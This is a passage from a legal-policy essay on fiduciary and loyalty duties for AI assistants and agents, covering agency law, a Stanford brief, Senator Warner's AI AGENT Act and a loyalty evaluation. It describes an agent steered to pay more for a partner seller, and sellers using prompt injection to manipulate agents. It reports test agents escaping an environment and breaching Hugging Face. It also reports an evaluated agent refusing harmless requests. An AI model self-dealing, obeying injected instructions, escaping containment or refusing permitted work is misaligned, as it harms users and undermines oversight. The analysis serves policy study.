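- **Care:** it must monitor for harms that build up too gradually for a user to notice, such as growing dependence or delusion.
- **Good faith:** it may revise the assistant only for purposes consistent with the relationship that users have invested in.
- **Candour:** it must tell users the important facts at the start, and again when the assistant changes materially.

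Lange's duty of loyalty is stricter than the SEC's, which lets clients consent to many conflicts of interest. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a business she profits from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, and Lange applies the same reasoning to a developer that trains an assistant to maximize engagement. The developer must eliminate the conflict, neutralize it, or stop the activity. Lange sees no conflict in training on feedback that tracks real benefit to the user. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to that benefit, so relying on them is at first a question of competence, but it becomes a question of loyalty if the developer knows the ratings are misleading and doesn't correct for this because doing so would reduce engagement.

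Lange acknowledges that the duty of care requires the developer to observe its users more closely to catch slow harms, which gives it even more power over them.

Lange leaves out open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) when users run or modify them on their own. The developer of such a model cannot monitor conversations or revise the user's copy, so most of Lange's care and good faith duties would have nothing to apply to. The duty of loyalty is less clear-cut, because if the developer trained the model to favor its own products, that bias would remain in the downloaded copy.

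Lange proposes standards for how AI companies organize themselves but does not give users grounds to sue, so a company might owe everything on Lange's list and still win in court.

### Agency law and the problem of control

Genasci Smith and colleagues want AI companies to owe users a duty of loyalty, but doubt that common law will impose one. They reason from agency law, which covers people who act on another's behalf, such as a broker selling a house. Software cannot be an agent in this sense, because the law treats it as a tool of whoever uses it. The company is unlikely to be one either, they argue, because an agent works under the direct control of the person it acts for, and users do not control an AI company. They conclude that the duty will require a statute or regulation.

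The Stanford argument about agency is sound. A user can set a budget for an AI agent or tell it to stop, but has no say in how the company trains it. But agency is only one kind of fiduciary relationship. Trustees are also fiduciaries, even though beneficiaries generally cannot give them orders, and that lack of control is part of the reason for the duty. Marks relies on the courts' power to recognize fiduciary relationships from the facts, so a court could accept the Stanford argument and still find for the user.

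A position paper submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, *Agents Aren't Agents*, goes further and questions whether agency law suits AI. Several parties shape what an AI agent does, including the company that trains the model, the one that hosts it, the developer that builds a product on it, and the user. The legal position varies across the paper's examples. Someone who asks ChatGPT to find the cheapest flight has no agency relationship, because the system only does research. Someone who books through an airline's own AI agent is at best dealing with the airline's agent, like a customer at a ticket counter. But if a literary agency used AI to pitch an author's book to publishers, the agency would be the author's agent.

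The paper also argues that an AI system cannot be wholly loyal to its user, because its developer's safety instructions take priority and without them it might obey illegal or harmful orders. That priority is a weak reason to reject a duty of loyalty, since human agents do not have to break the law for their principals either. An assistant that recommends a worse fund for a commission betrays its user in a way that one refusing to help with fraud does not.

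The objection about contracts is more serious. As *Agents Aren't Agents* points out, the parties can modify an agent's duties by contract, and AI providers often use their terms of service to require arbitration, rule out class actions and cap liability. A registered adviser's clients have firmer protection because they cannot waive the adviser's federal duty. Marks would not let AI deployers rely on such terms, but a court would have to agree.

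### Which disagreements concern law, ethics or facts

Courts would decide whether a fiduciary relationship requires the user's control and whether *Lowe* protects text that a model writes for one reader. The Supreme Court could settle what the Advisers Act means nationwide, but common law varies by state, so a ruling for users in California would not bind courts in Texas.

Lange's central claims are that inviting someone's trust creates an obligation, and that a developer can wrong a user by acting under a conflict of interest even if no harm results. These claims are ethical, so courts could reject every fiduciary claim against AI companies without showing that Lange is mistaken. The dispute with Khan and Pozen over business models is partly factual, since it depends on how AI companies earn money and whether this changes the advice.

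Applying Marks's test also requires facts about how people use these systems. Mills reported that about 26 percent of UK consumers trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, and that few realize they would have no formal route to compensation. Expressing trust in a survey is weaker evidence of reliance than moving one's savings on a tool's advice, but the figure suggests that more than a credulous few rely on these tools. Facts about loyalty are harder to get because the company holds them. A user who suspects that an assistant favors its maker's partners cannot see what its training rewarded, and would usually have to survive a motion to dismiss before a court ordered the company to reveal it.

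## Proposals to write a duty of loyalty for AI agents into law

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) uses an example to show how an AI agent can follow its instructions and still be disloyal. A user asks the agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and pays $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty under agency law.

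A company that deploys a language model could make it prefer certain sellers by adding one sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany whatever the user types. Models generally give the company's instructions priority over the user's. In early 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked a platform's instructions first, then a developer's, then the user's. The instruction to prefer certain sellers would therefore outrank the user's interest in saving $25.

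Scholars disagree about whether courts could impose a duty of loyalty for AI agents without a statute. In the summer of 2026, a Stanford policy brief and a bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed writing such a duty into law.

### The Stanford brief's four obligations

Genasci Smith and colleagues would place the duty on both the developer and the deployer. They would not place it on the software, which is not a legal person and has no assets to pay a judgment. A company would have to:

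- disclose any commercial relationship, such as a referral fee, that could influence the agent's decisions;
- keep the agent from steering users toward the company's own products or its partners' in ways that materially undermine users' interests;
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use;
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, or actions in sensitive fields such as finance.

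In the $450 example, the company would have to tell the user about its deal with the seller. It would probably also have to stop the agent from choosing the more expensive offer, though the word "materially" leaves room to argue over whether $25 is enough to count. The limit on data would also help protect the user, because a seller who learned that the user would pay up to $500 could raise the price. The consent requirement would do little, since a purchase of this size is hardly high-stakes.

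The duty would apply only while an agent performs a task using authority that the user has delegated. This limit is modeled on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on private pensions, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. An employer is a fiduciary when it manages its workers' pension plan, but not when it sets their wages. An AI company would likewise owe loyalty while its agent shops for a user, but not when it sets the price of a subscription.

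Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with health care and finance, where companies already have fiduciary duties. This is cautious, but it would at first leave out the $450 purchase and the shopping and travel agents the brief uses as examples.

In the brief, Genasci Smith and colleagues also argue that private lawsuits would not be enough to enforce the duty, even if Congress gave users the right to sue. Users cannot see when an agent steers them, and each loses little. A user who loses $25 is unlikely to sue, but a company whose agent did this a million times would cost its users $25 million. They therefore also want digital identifiers that link each agent to the company responsible for it, a federal privacy law, and mandatory reports of harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive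 practices, but the 2024 AI cases they cite concerned companies that exaggerated what their products could do.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act for comment on June 29, 2026, and Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. The bill is both a competition and a consumer protection measure. Online platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to let users choose an AI agent to shop, post or change settings for them. Goodman explains in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that if a shopper chose Amazon's own assistant, Alexa, Amazon would have to make sure Alexa served the shopper's interests.

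The bill defines a custodial user agent as software that a user has expressly authorized to interact with a large platform on the user's behalf. Its provider is anyone who operates or offers it, including people who run an agent only for themselves. Those people would apparently have to register with the FTC and owe duties to themselves.

Section 3(g) of the June draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) from Senator Mark Warner's office, lists the agent's duties. It must:

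- reasonably protect the user's data;
- not act in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, causes the user foreseeable harm, or departs from the user's directions or reasonable expectations;
- use the data only to provide the service, and never for advertising, profiling or sale;
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request;
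- not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission.

In a one-page summary of its draft bill, Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) wrote that AI agents with access to email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". The bill itself never uses the word "fiduciary", so courts would have less reason to interpret it using older fiduciary case law.

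No contract, terms of service or consent could waive these duties. That is stricter than both the Stanford proposal, which lets users consent to other uses of their data, and the SEC's rule, which lets clients consent to a disclosed conflict of interest. A user probably could not agree to pay $25 more for the item in return for a free agent, even if they were happy to.

A provider would have to register with the FTC before its agent used a platform's interface. It could register by attesting to its own compliance, and the FTC or an independent certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. Certification would create a presumption that the provider complies, which the FTC could rebut with evidence. A certification body could not get most of its revenue from a single provider or platform, but this limit is a weak guarantee of independence because all of the body's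 revenue could still come from the industry.

The FTC could deregister a provider or seek penalties, counting each affected user as a separate violation. This largely solves the problem of small losses in the $450 seller deal, because a million overcharged users would mean a million violations. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue. Another bill in the same package, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, does let survivors sue, according to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office.

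Goodman points out that in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. Relying on the FTC therefore risks letting an agency under closer political control decide which companies' agents may use the largest platforms.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the introduced bill has the same main parts as the June draft: access to platforms, duties that users cannot waive, registration, certification and per-user penalties. Small differences in the wording of the duties could still matter. In late July the bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee, and the official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) listed Warner as its only sponsor. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Warner will have to introduce it again.

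### Assistants that only give advice

An assistant that only gives advice would fall outside the June draft. If an assistant recommends a fund to the 58-year-old who asked how to invest $50,000, and she buys the fund herself, the assistant has not dealt with any platform on her behalf. It would owe her nothing under the draft, even if the fund's manager had paid for the recommendation. The duties would apply if she authorized the assistant to place the order on a large enough platform.

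The Stanford proposal has much the same limit, because it covers only delegated tasks. The company in the $450 example could probably avoid both proposals by having its assistant recommend the $450 seller and leaving the user to click "buy".

Under the draft, AI services can count as large platforms, so the maker of a very popular assistant might have to open it to competitors' agents, yet owe its own users no duty of loyalty when advising them.

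Some agents that do act for users might escape the duties too. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and appears to the platform as the user. The draft defines a custodial user agent as one with authority to act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A company that ignored those conditions could argue that its agent did not meet the definition and so owed none of the duties.

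In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that conversational assistants should have fiduciary duties even when they only give advice. Erickson's reasons are much like Lange's. A company would have to disclose a conflict of interest, eliminate it, or have the assistant decline to answer. For instance, if payday lenders funded the platform, the assistant would have to say so when a user asked about small-business loans.

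Erickson responds to the objection that the duty is unworkable by arguing that law firms and medical practices could have made the same complaint. The comparison is imperfect, since a law firm chooses its clients and knows what each has hired it to do, while an assistant answers questions from anyone about almost anything. But Erickson is right that advice can do as much damage as action. Biased advice about $50,000 in savings could easily cost a user more than a $25 overcharge, whether the user or the assistant carries out the transaction.

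### Duties on software, measures for providers

The June draft places its duties on the "custodial user agent", which it defines as software. Genasci Smith and colleagues consider this approach unenforceable. An earlier bill on communications platforms from Senator Mark Warner's office defined a similar agent as "an entity" with the user's authorization, a definition that would cover a company.

The wording matters most for self-dealing. The draft bars conduct that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". In the $450 example, the company behind the software benefits, but the software does not. The FTC could argue that the two are the same for this purpose, or rely on other clauses. Paying $25 too much is a foreseeable harm, the user reasonably expects the lower price for identical goods, and a prudent buyer would have taken it. The draft would therefore probably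 prohibit the purchase.

Section 3(g) would not clearly prohibit the deal itself. If both sellers charged $425, the company could take money for choosing one of them, because the user would suffer no detriment, and section 3(g) would not require it to disclose the payment. Riedl and Desai explain that agency law is stricter, because an agent may not use the position to get a material benefit from others. The required records would show the $450 purchase, but not necessarily the $425 offer that the agent passed over.

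The provider's own obligation is to maintain "reasonable measures" to ensure that its agents comply. A company that told its agent to favor a seller would be very unlikely to meet that requirement. The draft also attributes violations to the provider if they form a "pattern or practice".

A bias that nobody chose is harder to deal with. Suppose training has left a model biased toward sellers that write long product descriptions, and one of them is the provider's partner. If the provider tested for bias and missed this one, it might not be responsible for an isolated bad purchase. But another clause appears to let the FTC deregister a provider after any violation by one of its agents, even an isolated one. Congress would need to reconcile the two. It could also place the duties directly on the provider and prohibit conduct that benefits the provider, its affiliates or its commercial partners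 at the user's expense. The SEC's withdrawn 2023 proposal had a similar gap for affiliates.

### Mistakes, manipulation and advertising

Loyal agents can still make expensive mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The bill does not settle whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider bears the loss. The June draft would only set up a working group to propose ways to prevent harm from agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes. It mentions harm to businesses and the government but not to consumers.

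Riedl and Desai are fairly relaxed about such errors, because a user's bank can often reverse a payment that the agent had no authority to make. A reversal works for a mistaken order, although the cost may fall on a seller who did nothing wrong. It would not help the user who paid $450, since the agent stayed within the $500 limit. Under a simpler rule in agency law, a human agent who may spend $100 but spends $150 can owe the other $50. A statute could complement a duty of loyalty by making the AI agent's provider pay that difference.

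Sellers may also try to manipulate agents. Language models sometimes fail to distinguish the user's instructions from text on a web page, so a seller can plant its own instructions in the page, a technique called prompt injection. The agent might then buy the $450 item even though its provider has no deal with anyone. The draft's duty of care and "reasonable measures" would give the provider a reason to defend against this but would put no obligation on the seller. Existing law against deceptive practices would probably apply to a seller who hid false instructions in a page. It is less clear what the law should do about a seller who writes honest product descriptions in whatever style models favor.

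Davis Wright Tremaine also warns that the bill could disrupt online advertising. Agents that compare price and quality may ignore advertisements and offers meant to prompt impulse purchases, and providers could not make money from users' data. The firm expects providers to turn to subscriptions, flat fees or sponsorship by businesses. Some of this disruption is intended, because an agent that favors whoever pays most is of little use to a shopper. However, the bill would hurt people who cannot afford a subscription and would have accepted a free agent that showed them labeled advertisements. Congress could allow advertisements that the user sees while prohibiting payments that change what the agent buys.

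### When loyalty to the user harms others

Riedl and Desai vary their example to show that a company's ethics can also conflict with loyalty. An agent looking for a phonograph under $500 finds two sellers with identical products. It buys from the more expensive seller because that seller has committed to ending animal cruelty, which the agent learned to value in training. Nobody paid to influence the choice, but under agency law the agent would still have put its own values ahead of the user's interest. They conclude that developers should train an agent to be loyal to its user except where the action would break the law.

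That exception may be too narrow, because legal conduct can harm other people. Riedl and Desai describe bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations, which raises the cost for diners and leaves the restaurant with an empty table if nobody buys. Where the law permits this, a loyal agent would apparently have to help. As a partial answer, they propose that an agent disclose whom it represents, so that the restaurant can refuse. Erickson would let a fiduciary assistant refuse "highly unethical" acts as well as illegal ones, and suggests considering whether the harm falls on the user or on others. This broader exception gives the company more room to impose its own morals.

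Warner's June draft has no rule on harm to third parties, but its wording suggests a workable compromise. It prohibits an agent from managing the user's affairs in a way inconsistent with the user's directions. An agent that openly declines a task arguably hasn't breached that duty, because it hasn't managed anything, but one that quietly buys the more expensive phonograph probably has. The company could therefore keep its ethical limits as long as the agent told the user about them, and a user who cared about animal cruelty could ask for the seller with the better record.

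A duty owed to users would do little for the victims of an agent that no user is directing. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Warner cited the incident when announcing his bills. Preventing a similar incident depends on testing and security rules, which Warner put in a separate bill.

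### Testing whether an agent is loyal

The legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts that monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways to keep human agents loyal, will work on AI agents that act quickly and make decisions people cannot readily interpret. Goodman, who draws on Kolt's work, adds that developers cannot yet produce reliable records of why an agent acted as it did. A mistake about what a user wants may also look like favoritism. A user who gets the $450 item cannot tell whether the agent was biased or judged that seller more reliable.

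These are good reasons to doubt an agent's explanations of its choices, but an examiner can measure those choices without knowing why the agent made them. The examiner could submit the same request many times, with and without the seller's deal in the system prompt, and compare the prices paid. The SEC suggested a similar comparison in its withdrawn 2023 proposal.

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, is an early attempt to test loyalty. Greenwood proposes that companies promise specific duties by contract, without waiting for legislation. Some legal software companies already agree to act as a law firm's agent in a limited way, which helps protect the confidentiality of lawyer-client communications. But when Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026, none included a duty of loyalty.

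For the test, Greenwood wrote a contract setting out the agent's duties and a file of one user's preferences, including approved sellers and a $200 limit per purchase. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, received instructions based on both and responded to 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and 7 about businesses. Seven automated checks tested for particular behaviors, such as letting a seller's commission influence a recommendation. A larger model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each response matched what a loyal agent should do.

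The judge passed 33 of the 40 consumer responses and all 7 business ones. In each of the failures, the agent refused a harmless request it should have fulfilled, which avoids accusations of self-dealing but does not serve the user. For example, when asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that it could only carry out transactions with approved sellers.

Only three scenarios tested conflicts of interest. The agent passed the automated check in all three, but the judge gave it only 0.50 out of 1 on a request for the best 65-inch television under $1,500 because it had not clearly disclosed its commercial ties. All 47 responses also passed a check on whether the agent let the user confirm or correct a purchase. That result overstates the agent's performance, because responses that involved no purchase also passed, including the refusal to value the Honda.

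Greenwood acknowledges that the scenarios are not a representative sample, that the judge's scores may vary between runs, and that the test does not cover prompt injection, long conversations or incentives from training. The model tested is also several generations behind current commercial models. The most important limit for the $450 example is that Greenwood told the model to be loyal, whereas the company in that example tells its agent to favor a seller. Passing Greenwood's test is weak evidence of how an agent behaves under such an instruction. To find out, an examiner would need the company's actual system prompt. The certification bodies in Warner's draft could require providers to hand it over, but the draft does not oblige them to.
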